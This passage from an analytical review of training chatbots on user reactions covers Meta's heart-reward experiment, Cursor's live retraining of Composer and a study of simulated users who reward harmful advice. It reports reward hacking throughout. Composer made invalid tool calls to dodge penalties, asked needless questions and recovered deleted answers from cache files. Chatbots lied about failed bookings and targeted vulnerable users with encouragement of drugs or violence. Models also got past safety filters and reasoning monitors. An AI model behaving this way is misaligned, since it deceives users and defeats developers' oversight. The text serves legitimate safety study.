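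The goodbyes explain little of the gain, however. If a goodbye doubles the chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes in the aggressive version would raise the overall heart rate by only about 2%. Reply length barely changed, and Han and colleagues think the main change was in tone, as replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks.

Another possible explanation is that conversations became shorter. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) warns that a model can improve its result in an A/B test by changing what users send, without answering any given message better. Meta counted hearts per prompt. If people give one heart as they leave, a chatbot that makes conversations end sooner will get more hearts per prompt even if users like it no better. A 22% drop in conversation length would then be enough to produce the entire 28% rise. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but it is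 plausible because the number of follow-up questions was halved. Counting hearts per user would help settle the question.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. The heart model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues thought it would probably be useful only for improving tone or style. This is a serious limitation when someone asks for relationship advice, because a warm reply can still give bad advice.

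Other data on user approval gives some reason to worry. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Conversations with the potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their view of reality, received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of Claude. But the share was well below average when Claude appeared to have distorted users' value judgements or actions.

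### Why refusals lose

Users seldom give a heart to a chatbot's refusal, even when refusing was right, so the heart model sometimes gave proper refusals low scores. Han and colleagues used a small safety classifier to remove examples of users rewarding unsafe replies from the model's training data, but this helped only marginally. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that removing those examples didn't add any in which users rewarded refusals, so the hearts in the data still went to warm, compliant replies.

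The team decided against heavy filtering, which would have complicated training and might have introduced new biases. They kept the adversarial examples and relied on the safety reward to counteract their effect. This partly worked, since violations rose by less than 1.5 percentage points. But the safety reward applied only to the provocative prompts, while the Love reward applied to messages from real users. If a user made a borderline request, the chatbot had to rely on caution it had learned from a different set of prompts.

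Correcting the labels may work better than deleting examples. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on users' next messages in logged conversations, and used another language model to find complaints about justified refusals. It found only about 572 among some 186,000 examples. Correcting their labels turned a small reward model's strong bias against refusals into a milder bias towards them. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 90.4% on tests where it should prefer a refusal, but fell from 97.0% to 72.0% on tests where it should prefer a helpful answer to a harmless request.

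It is harder to measure how much refusals discourage users, because people who get refused tend to ask for different things from everyone else. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, addressed this by using the randomness in how chatbots choose their words. The same model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses nearly identical requests, so any difference in what users do next is probably due to the refusal. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal cut the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Where the effect exists, rewarding a model for keeping the conversation going also rewards it for refusing less.

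*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) provides some evidence on the other side. In two public collections of conversations, refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were about equally common among replies that drew praise and those that drew complaints. It also found that users tended to praise chatbots for going along with improper requests. Both findings can be true, because the bias could be too small to notice across all traffic and still be large for the few requests that a chatbot ought to refuse.

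The user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people reacted most negatively when a chatbot refused directly and least negatively when it partially complied. Training on reactions could therefore teach a chatbot to refuse more tactfully, which would be an improvement, or to provide part of what it should withhold.

### Do hearts bring people back?

One argument for using hearts is that they are linked to retention. Han and colleagues looked at users' first day on Meta AI and whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts they had sent and images they had generated. An increase of ten percentage points in a user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. If 20% of users normally stayed, 8% higher odds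 would raise that to about 21.3%.

This is only a correlation. Someone who already likes a chatbot is more likely both to give hearts and to return, and getting people to give more hearts may not make them like it more. The aggressive version also raised the heart rate only from 0.1% to 0.128%, or 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, and the heart ratio means hearts per message, a rise of that size would increase the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. Retention is also a form of engagement, so even a causal link wouldn't show that users were better off.

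### Are balanced weights enough?

Han and colleagues argue that trying several weights is an effective way to limit over-optimisation, and they consider the moderate version a healthy balance. Their view has some merit, because that version lost little measured helpfulness and didn't get stuck repeating goodbyes, and Meta could compare it with the alternatives before choosing.

But the team found the hack by reading the chatbot's replies. The aggressive version had the highest score from the heart model and the most hearts from users, so a release check based on either would have ranked it first. The team could count goodbyes only once they knew to look for them. They concede that manual inspection and a sentiment classifier do not scale and can miss finer changes. Lowering the weight makes a hack rarer but also harder to spot. A reviewer who read 50 of the moderate version's replies would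 expect to find one "bye", which might well be appropriate.

The experiment also covered only one round of training. If Meta had repeated the process, the next heart model would have learned from conversations with a chatbot that already said goodbye too often, and the problem could have grown worse. Nobody has published a test of this with heart reactions.

For future work, Han and colleagues suggest replacing the weighted mix with a constraint, which could take the form

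$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{Love}}(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_{\text{help}}(x,y) \ge c.$$

In a weighted mix, a big enough gain in Love can make up for any loss of helpfulness. Under the constraint, a reply whose helpfulness score is below $c$ is unacceptable however many hearts it might earn. They expect the constraint to allow a goodbye at the natural end of a conversation but prevent repeated ones. It would not prevent a hack that the helpfulness model wrongly scores as a good reply.

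Meta's later work on social chatbots was more cautious. In the end, Nie and colleagues did not use predicted hearts even to rank candidate replies. They found that some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, drew a different mix of positive and negative reactions than others did, so a reward model could score well by recognising the kind of conversation instead of judging the reply. Fixing the reward model was not always enough. When they hid all emojis from it, the chatbot's average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages.

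*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) builds on Meta's heart experiment by predicting several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction. Developers can then see which behaviour is raising the score and penalise it if it looks like a hack. This should make hacks easier to diagnose, but only if they show up in the chosen behaviours.

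No later publication appears to have repeated Meta's comparison of several weights on live users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), written partly by Meta researchers, trained models on what users wrote in fixed conversation logs. It predicts major gains from letting a deployed model keep updating on its own conversations.

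## Cursor's coding model, retrained several times a day

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has already run this kind of loop on a live product. Its Composer model is a coding agent that reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains Composer on its users' reactions. RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. Cursor can release a new checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, as often as every five hours. At that pace it could match Meta's 15 versions in just over three days.

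### The forerunner, Tab

Cursor first tried the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. A bad suggestion is distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

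$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. The real reward also allows for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the benefit came from dropping suggestions users would have rejected.

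The need for speed comes from the training method, known as policy gradient. It changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises the average reward fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is what the model does and $R$ is the reward. Cursor can estimate the right-hand side from its logs, but only if the current policy produced them. Say the old version showed one kind of suggestion 40% of the time, and an update cut that to 10%. The old logs contain four times as many of those suggestions as the new version would show, so a second update based on them would keep penalizing suggestions that the first had mostly removed. Cursor therefore released each new version and collected fresh data from it, which took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab.

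### Round the Composer loop

Cursor's editor records how people respond to Composer's work. Cursor gathers billions of tokens of these interactions, converts the reactions into rewards, and uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs automated tests on the new checkpoint to check that nothing has become significantly worse. One of these tests is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

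Cursor keeps most details of the reward secret. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano declined to describe the reward signal, but said that in real-time training Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about something the model produced.

Live training supplements a much larger amount of training in simulated coding sessions. Using real users removes two problems with simulation. A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well, but the programmer is much harder to simulate. Cassano says the model can also sometimes detect that it is in a simulation, and then tries tricks that it doesn't use in production.

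Training on live users creates other problems, though. In a simulation, Cursor can have the model attempt one task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, but a live user provides only one attempt. The signal is therefore noisy, and each update needs a large batch of data. A failed attempt also wastes a customer's time. The model has to be good before live training starts, because people who dislike it will stop using it and provide no feedback.

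Cursor reports an A/B test of Composer 1.5 among users of Auto, a setting in which Cursor picks the model. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. These are useful measures, since a programmer who keeps an edit has usually found some use for it. But Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes, margins of error, or the number of checkpoints the gains took. Kept edits also feed into the reward, so the test partly measured what the model had been trained to do, as OpenAI's test of GPT-4o did.

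### Two ways to escape a penalty

Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to take actions such as reading a file or running a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls from the training data. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward.

Composer learned to make broken calls even though it never trained on examples of them, probably because training made the responses it did penalise less likely. When Composer made a valid attempt at a hard task and failed, that attempt became less likely, so other outputs had to become more likely. These included broken calls, which training did not penalise. A drug trial that ignored everyone who dropped out would have a similar flaw, since the patients who did worst might be missing from the results.

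Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not say how Cursor discovered the problem.

The second hack was to ask clarifying questions instead of writing risky code. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question. Suppose, for example, that an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −2 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0.

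| Chance that the user keeps the edit | Expected reward for editing | Reward for asking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.2 | 0 |
| 30% | −1.1 | 0 |

The best policy under this reward edits only in the first case. In the other two it asks a question, even if the request was clear, and it can keep asking without penalty. Tab's reward also gave zero for doing nothing, but that was useful because nobody had asked Tab for anything, whereas a programmer who gives Composer a job wants it done.

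Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. The trouble was that the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely the model edited, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had left it alone. Cursor noticed through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but hasn't published the new formula. In the invented example, a charge of 0.5 per question would be enough to make the model edit in the 60% case and still ask in the 30% case. (Meta's heart reward pushed the other way, towards fewer questions.)

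This hack could also have made Cursor's published results look better. With 100 tasks from each row of the table, a model that edits every time makes 300 edits, of which users keep 180 (60%). A model that edits only in the safest cases makes 100 edits, of which users keep 90 (90%). The share of edits that users keep rises by half, while the amount of useful work falls by half. Latency might fall too, because a question is usually quicker to write than an edit. Cursor does not say whether its A/B test came before or after the fix, and it did not publish the editing rate with the results.

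### Do real users expose hacks?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that a hack is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a "bug report".

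This argument has some merit. If Composer writes code that doesn't run, the programmer usually finds out within minutes, then undoes the edit or complains. Cursor's later experience with simulated tasks also supports the contrast. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from the code. In one case it found a leftover cache file and extracted a deleted function's signature from it. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor needed AI-based monitoring tools to find these shortcuts. When a customer asks for a new feature, there is no deleted answer for the model to recover.

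The two hacks in live training are weaker evidence for the claim. Cursor found the one involving questions through monitoring, and it doesn't say that users' complaints led to either discovery. A user's objection helps only if it affects the reward or reaches a person who can act on it. Users were presumably annoyed by broken calls and needless questions, but their annoyance could not correct the model while Cursor's system was discarding the examples with broken calls and giving the questions no penalty.

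Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must by definition produce a better model. That is true, but the whole difficulty lies in the "if". A reward based on reactions can capture only what users notice in time. Suppose a shortcut earns an extra 0.2 when the user doesn't notice it and costs 1 when the user does. If $d$ is the chance of noticing before Cursor calculates the reward, training favours the shortcut when

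$$0.2(1-d) > d,$$

which means when $d$ is below about 17%. Code that crashes at once is well above that level. A security hole may be far below it, as may a test that the model has quietly weakened so that it passes, or a tangled design that will cost another programmer a week next year. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so harm that takes months to appear has no chance of affecting that reward. By the time someone finds it, hundreds of checkpoints may have gone live.

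Coding is still a relatively favourable case for learning from user feedback, because programmers can run the code and many of them can judge it. People who ask a chatbot for medical or relationship advice often have no comparable check. The simulated customers in Kongsilp's experiment had none either, and they thanked the model for jobs it had failed to do.

### Less time to test

Fast cycles keep Composer's data fully or almost fully on-policy, which Jackson and colleagues say reduces the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. This benefits safety, but collection, training, testing and release all have to fit into the same five hours, and some useful tests take longer. Cursor could release more than 30 checkpoints in the week that one of Meta's A/B tests takes. Expert testers also can't spend days examining a model that will be replaced within hours.

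Automated tests are fast but noisy. If a model scored about 61% on a benchmark of 500 tasks, each run once, the standard error of the difference between two versions would be roughly three percentage points, so the benchmark could easily miss a one-point decline. Cursor reduces this noise by running its tasks several times. A stricter threshold would catch smaller declines but also block more good updates. Even a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly reject between one and two harmless checkpoints a week at Cursor's fastest pace. Missed declines matter more when updates are frequent, because small losses can add up.

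The content of the tests also matters. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) lists evaluations of code quality, instruction following, handling of ambiguous requests, and responses to interruptions. Another checks whether the model edits code when it should only answer a question, the reverse of the clarifying-question hack. The list has no separate test for security flaws or willingness to help with an attack.

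The technical report presented CursorBench as free of contamination from training data. Four months later, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that an old copy of Cursor's codebase had accidentally been included in the training data for that model, which Cursor built with SpaceXAI. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor left the benchmark out of its published comparison and said it had removed the data for future models. There's no indication that the leak affected the live Composer loop, but a company that relies on automated tests to approve several releases a day is very vulnerable to this kind of mistake.

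Cursor also says little about limiting total drift. Its technical report describes a KL penalty in simulated training, but Cursor's account of real-time training mentions only a check for significant regressions, with no KL penalty or comparison with a fixed baseline.

### Later versions and longer tasks

Cursor's announcements since then have focused on simulated training. While training Composer 2, staff watched for unexpected habits and sometimes added rewards to correct them, for instance when the model began leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a method much like the hindsight training described earlier. It inserts a short hint where the model went wrong, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model towards what it would have done with the hint. This can correct one bad tool call among hundreds, an error that a single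 reward at the end of the task would barely reflect.

Neither announcement says whether the five-hour loop continues. Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, including records of developers working with agents, but training on such records differs from updating a live model on reactions to its own work. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), and the product became Grok Build on 30 November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). Composer 2.5 was still in service earlier that month.

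Longer tasks will probably slow the loop. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before a user looks at the result. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work instead of one edit. Cassano says Cursor has been shortening the cycle while it works out the right training settings, and will have to lengthen it as tasks grow. That would leave more time for testing, but with more steps in each task, it would be harder to tell which ones made the result good or bad.

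Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations or kinds of work. If one customer's staff rewarded bad habits, such as skipping security checks, a separate model would keep those habits from spreading to other customers. But each model would learn from fewer people, so its updates would be noisier, and it would need its own tests. Cursor has not reported any results from this.

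Other companies have described related systems. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which provides infrastructure for Composer's training, told Sequoia Capital that his company helps many customers with reinforcement learning, but he did not name another customer that retrains on live users every few hours. OpenAI's continuously trained router for GPT-5 is less similar, because its updates don't change how any of the models replies.

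## Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Cursor's argument for live training depends on users objecting when a model cheats them, but some users won't. Someone who wants permission to gamble may thank a chatbot for giving it, and a user may thank a chatbot for confirming a booking without knowing that the booking failed. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model trains on this kind of feedback. The paper came out five months before OpenAI's GPT-4o update, and its models are now several generations old, so the exact rates of harm are out of date. The experiment is still worth describing in detail because the researchers controlled which users rewarded harm, which no company can do with live traffic.

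### Training on simulated thumbs

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, so every 160 conversations gave ten examples of each. They trained the chatbot on these examples, ran new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

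They used a training method called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. DPO needs a better and a worse reply to the same message, but KTO can learn from single replies, which suits thumbs because a user normally sees only one. It minimises the average of

$$1-\sigma\!\left(f\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-z_0\right]\right),$$

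where $f$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the model and the reference model, and the other symbols mean the same as in DPO. The loss falls as praised replies become more likely and criticised ones less likely.

There were four settings.

| Setting | What the user brings | What earns a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A problem such as gambling, drinking or violence | Approval of the behaviour |
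| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, table or ticket, which always fails | Not mentioning the failure |
| Risky advice | Doubts about trying something such as smoking | Getting the user to try it, because the simulated user then has a good time |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's views | Agreement |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated roughly 128,000 opening situations for these settings. The chatbot never saw the same one twice in a run, so it could not succeed by memorising replies.

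### What the chatbot learned

Before training, the chatbot mostly behaved well, apart from some lapses in the risky-advice setting and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings, and this grew more extreme with further training. In therapy conversations it encouraged drug use, theft and violence. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or acted as if it had never tried to book. When users asked about a risky action, it left out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead with it.

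The speed surprised the researchers, because KTO has no sophisticated way to search for better-rated replies. It can only reinforce what the model already produces, and a safety-trained model seldom produces anything terrible. But replies vary a little by chance, and the slightly more permissive ones got higher ratings. Training made such replies more common, and in the next round the most permissive of them again got higher ratings.

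Some behaviors also carried over from one setting to another. A model trained only on risky advice consistently lied about bookings, although it was never rewarded for that.

### Two users in a hundred

In those first runs, every user gave what Williams and colleagues call gameable feedback, meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. That is unrealistic for therapy conversations, where many people would value honest advice, so the researchers mixed gameable and non-gameable users. The chatbot's notes suggested that the gameable users were gullible or depended on its advice, and that the others made their own decisions.

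Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The harm to gameable users hardly depended on how rare they were.

An invented example shows why being in a small minority gives so little protection. Suppose gameable users rate approval of a bad habit at 9 and honest advice at 3, while other users rate approval at 2 and honest advice at 8. If $q$ is the chance that a particular user is gameable, approval earns the higher expected rating when

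$$9q+2(1-q) > 3q+8(1-q),$$

which means when $q$ is above 50%. A chatbot that knows nothing about its users has $q$ = 2% for all of them, so its best policy is to be honest with everyone. Now suppose its notes mention a trait found in 90% of gameable users and 1% of the rest. For a user with that trait, $q$ is about 65%, and the best policy switches to approval. The average rating hides the change. If the chatbot could recognise gameable users perfectly, its average would go from 7.90 to 8.02, and a developer watching that number would see a small improvement.

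The cue doesn't have to be related to gullibility. In one variation, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target the gameable users even faster. In another, half the users were gameable, but both kinds opened with the same messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users, and in 20% of conversations with users who would never have rewarded harmful advice, because it mistook them for gameable ones.

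The method of labeling harmful replies could exaggerate the contrast between the groups. GPT-4o-mini did the labeling, and on milder topics such as overspending it tended to label encouragement as harmful only when its input showed that the user was gullible, so the same reply could get different labels for different users. This can't explain the results for drugs or violence, where encouragement is plainly harmful to anyone.

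### Why standard tests showed so little

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models on two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The sycophancy tests check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer, and whether it praises a poem, argument or mathematical solution more when the user says they like it. The toxicity test measures how offensive the model's text is when it finishes sentences.

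Training often made little difference to these scores, even when every user had been gameable. When 2% of users in the therapy-talk setting were gameable, the difference from the original model disappeared. In the risky-advice setting, sycophancy scores improved as the chatbot's behaviour got worse, according to Williams and colleagues' forum post about the experiment.

The tests probably missed the harmful behaviour for two reasons. They measured something different, since someone can encourage a gambler without changing their mind about a quiz question. They also contained none of the cues that set off the behaviour. When a reader asked about adding those cues to the tests, the researchers expected much worse scores. But a tester has to know which cue to add, and would be unlikely to think of a favourite colour. A tester who doesn't know the cue can only sample ordinary conversations, and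 the rarer the vulnerable group, the more conversations it takes to certify that the group is safe.

### Adding safety data

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by mixing established safety data into every round of training. They used two public collections of human preferences, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. Neither helped much, even when safety data made up 75% of the training mix.

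The safety data improved the benchmark scores. In therapy talk, it made the model look less sycophantic and less toxic while the model kept giving harmful advice, so a developer could easily have concluded that the data had worked. This probably happened because the two kinds of training didn't conflict. The model could give safe replies to prompts like those in the safety data and harmful ones to users with the telltale traits. Meta's safety reward had a similar gap, since it applied to a different set of prompts from the reward for hearts.

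### Filtering with a second model

An outside judge should be able to help stop a chatbot from learning to recommend theft, because it can identify harmful advice even when the user liked it. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before they could be used as good examples. They tried a general instruction, a longer list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In some runs, they used vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

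In the booking setting, once the filter stopped the chatbot from lying that a booking had gone through, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking. Carroll (2024), in the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, describes a user who wanted tickets for an international film festival. The chatbot replied that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. This is harder to catch than the lie, because users will eventually discover that a booking failed but may never realize that anything went wrong if they dropped the plan.

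The filter missed this even though its instructions stated that users couldn't see the booking system's errors and that hiding an error was deception. The simulated error message may also have encouraged the new habit by instructing the chatbot not to suggest booking after an error.

Therapy talk went wrong for a different reason. The filter recognised and removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot became harmful anyway. According to the forum post, it learned from the borderline cases that were left. Suppose someone wants to go back to the casino, and the chatbot could reply "please don't", "I understand why you're tempted" or "go for it". The filter removes the third reply. A gameable user prefers the second to the first, so training moves the chatbot away from warnings and towards sympathy. This shift can continue past the filter's threshold because training changes the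 chatbot's general tendencies, and a more approving chatbot will produce some replies that are more approving than any it was trained on.

As this happened, the share of therapy conversations that the filter vetoed rose to almost 100%. A developer could treat a rising veto rate as a warning and stop training. This would be less useful for bookings, where the filter let the discouraging replies through.

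Removing every harmful example from the data isn't enough if slightly worse replies still get better ratings in the harmless examples that remain. Carroll compares the search for fixes to whack-a-mole, because the incentive to manipulate remains after each fix and may lead to subtler manipulation.

### Screening users and reading the model's reasoning

After Carroll's talk, someone asked whether a model could identify gameable users so that developers could leave their feedback out of training. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, since the chatbot's written reasoning sometimes named the traits that made a user vulnerable. But vulnerability may not be a fixed trait. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's susceptibility depended on how a message was framed. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, some of which lasted at least a week. A list of gullible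 users would miss people who are vulnerable only in certain situations.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning might expose manipulation more directly, but a monitor looking for openly bad intentions would have missed most cases in an exercise by Williams and colleagues. They asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning occasionally described exploiting the user, but it usually presented the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. In an extreme test, the model had notes that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user. Only one reply in 20 advised against taking it, and the reasoning behind one of the others was that the doctors were wrong. The instructions for this exercise were extreme, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer.

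### How much can simulated users prove?

The researchers wrote the harmful preferences into the simulation. In the overspending version of therapy talk, for example, they told the rating model that gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. The experiment therefore shows what training might do if some real people reward harmful answers, but it can't show how many do.

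Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they set out to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not how often it happens in practice. They argue that a small minority of gameable users would be enough for it to emerge, and give reasons to expect such a minority: people like having their views confirmed, rate replies before the consequences arrive, and often can't see what a chatbot has done. A few may also deliberately reward bad behaviour.

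This is a good defence of the booking setting, because users cannot mark down an error they cannot see. It is weaker for the risky-advice setting, where simulated users who take the risk reliably enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more highly. The researchers themselves call this unrealistic. They suggest that a chatbot could learn to identify the users who would enjoy the risk, but they demonstrated such targeting only in the therapy-talk setting.

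Repeating the experiment with live users would be expensive and would expose vulnerable people to a chatbot that encourages them to harm themselves. Williams and colleagues point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead real evaluators on factual and coding questions. They also note that, at the time, the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This pattern is suggestive at most, because other platforms may have trained on feedback without saying so.

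The models were small, but the same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The researchers expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, but they have no direct evidence for this. When they trained on conversations of up to ten turns, the training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than training on one or two turns. A much more capable model might exploit users more skilfully, or it might retain more of its safety training.

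Williams and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Later studies have tested parts of the experiment, but no one appears to have published a repeat of the whole thing, including the hidden minority, with a leading commercial model or live users.

### Waiting for the consequences

If people give misleading ratings because they don't yet know how things will turn out, developers could ask for the ratings later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advised shoppers. A typical shopper needed a television with 8K resolution and had to rely on the chatbot to say which models had it. Training on ratings given straight after the conversation taught the chatbot to claim that unsuitable televisions met the requirement, and shoppers became more satisfied even as they did worse.

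In the alternative method, a language model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the rater saw the outcome before giving a score. This differs from the hindsight training described earlier, in which a chatbot reconsiders its reply after seeing the user's next message. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. The simulated television stays the same even if an exaggerated claim raises the shopper's hopes.

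Liang and colleagues trained both chatbots on simulated ratings, then tested them with 200 real people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on A/B tests. People rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation, so a test based on those ratings would have shown little difference, even though one chatbot was leading many shoppers into bad purchases.

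Shopping is easy to simulate, however, because a television either has the feature or it doesn't, and the shoppers in the study chose from a few set questions and received prepared answers. It would be much harder to simulate what happens after someone leaves a partner or stops taking a medicine. But these results show real people approving of advice they later regretted, which Williams and colleagues could only assume.

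### Newer models competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used two newer small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. Training then favoured the winning messages. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure.

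Some of the percentage increases sound more dramatic than the underlying rates. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. Llama's social media disinformation was the exception, falling from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same training method.

Training can make a model less honest without gaining it much more of an audience, although El and Zou describe models trading one for the other. One training method increased misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches by 57%, but its share of wins against the untrained model rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If each of the 1,024 test products had one pitch, the number of misleading pitches rose from about nine to about fifteen, so chance may account for some of the increase.

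In one test, real people preferred a trained model's pitches to the original Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The study supports the general worry that pleasing an audience can make a model less honest, and it suggests that some of what pleases simulated people also pleases real ones. It doesn't test whether a model would single out a vulnerable minority.

### How common are vulnerable users?

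The best evidence about actual chatbot users comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which found, as noted earlier, that people often approve of potentially disempowering conversations. It also found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 of the 1.5 million Claude conversations it analysed. These signs included several crises at once, such as abuse, bereavement and thoughts of suicide.

That is about a sixth of the 2% in Williams and colleagues' experiment, and a person in crisis won't necessarily reward harmful advice. But a million conversations would still include more than 3,000 like this. According to the forum post, the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training data. If so, adding other kinds of users to a service doesn't make its vulnerable users any safer.

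The same study contains some counter-evidence. Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts chosen to tempt it into disempowering answers. They then selected the best replies using a preference model, which is a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting more strongly didn't raise the rate of disempowering answers much, whereas users' raw thumbs ratings would suggest a larger rise. A developer who trains on more carefully built preferences may therefore avoid much of the danger, although stronger selection didn't lower the rate either. The judge that identified disempowering answers was also inconsistent, and the researchers warn that the true effect may be smaller than measured.

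### Users who mislead on purpose

The users discussed so far have been sincere, if sometimes mistaken, but others might vote dishonestly to change what a shared model tells everyone. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that an ordinary user could do this to small open models using only messages and votes.

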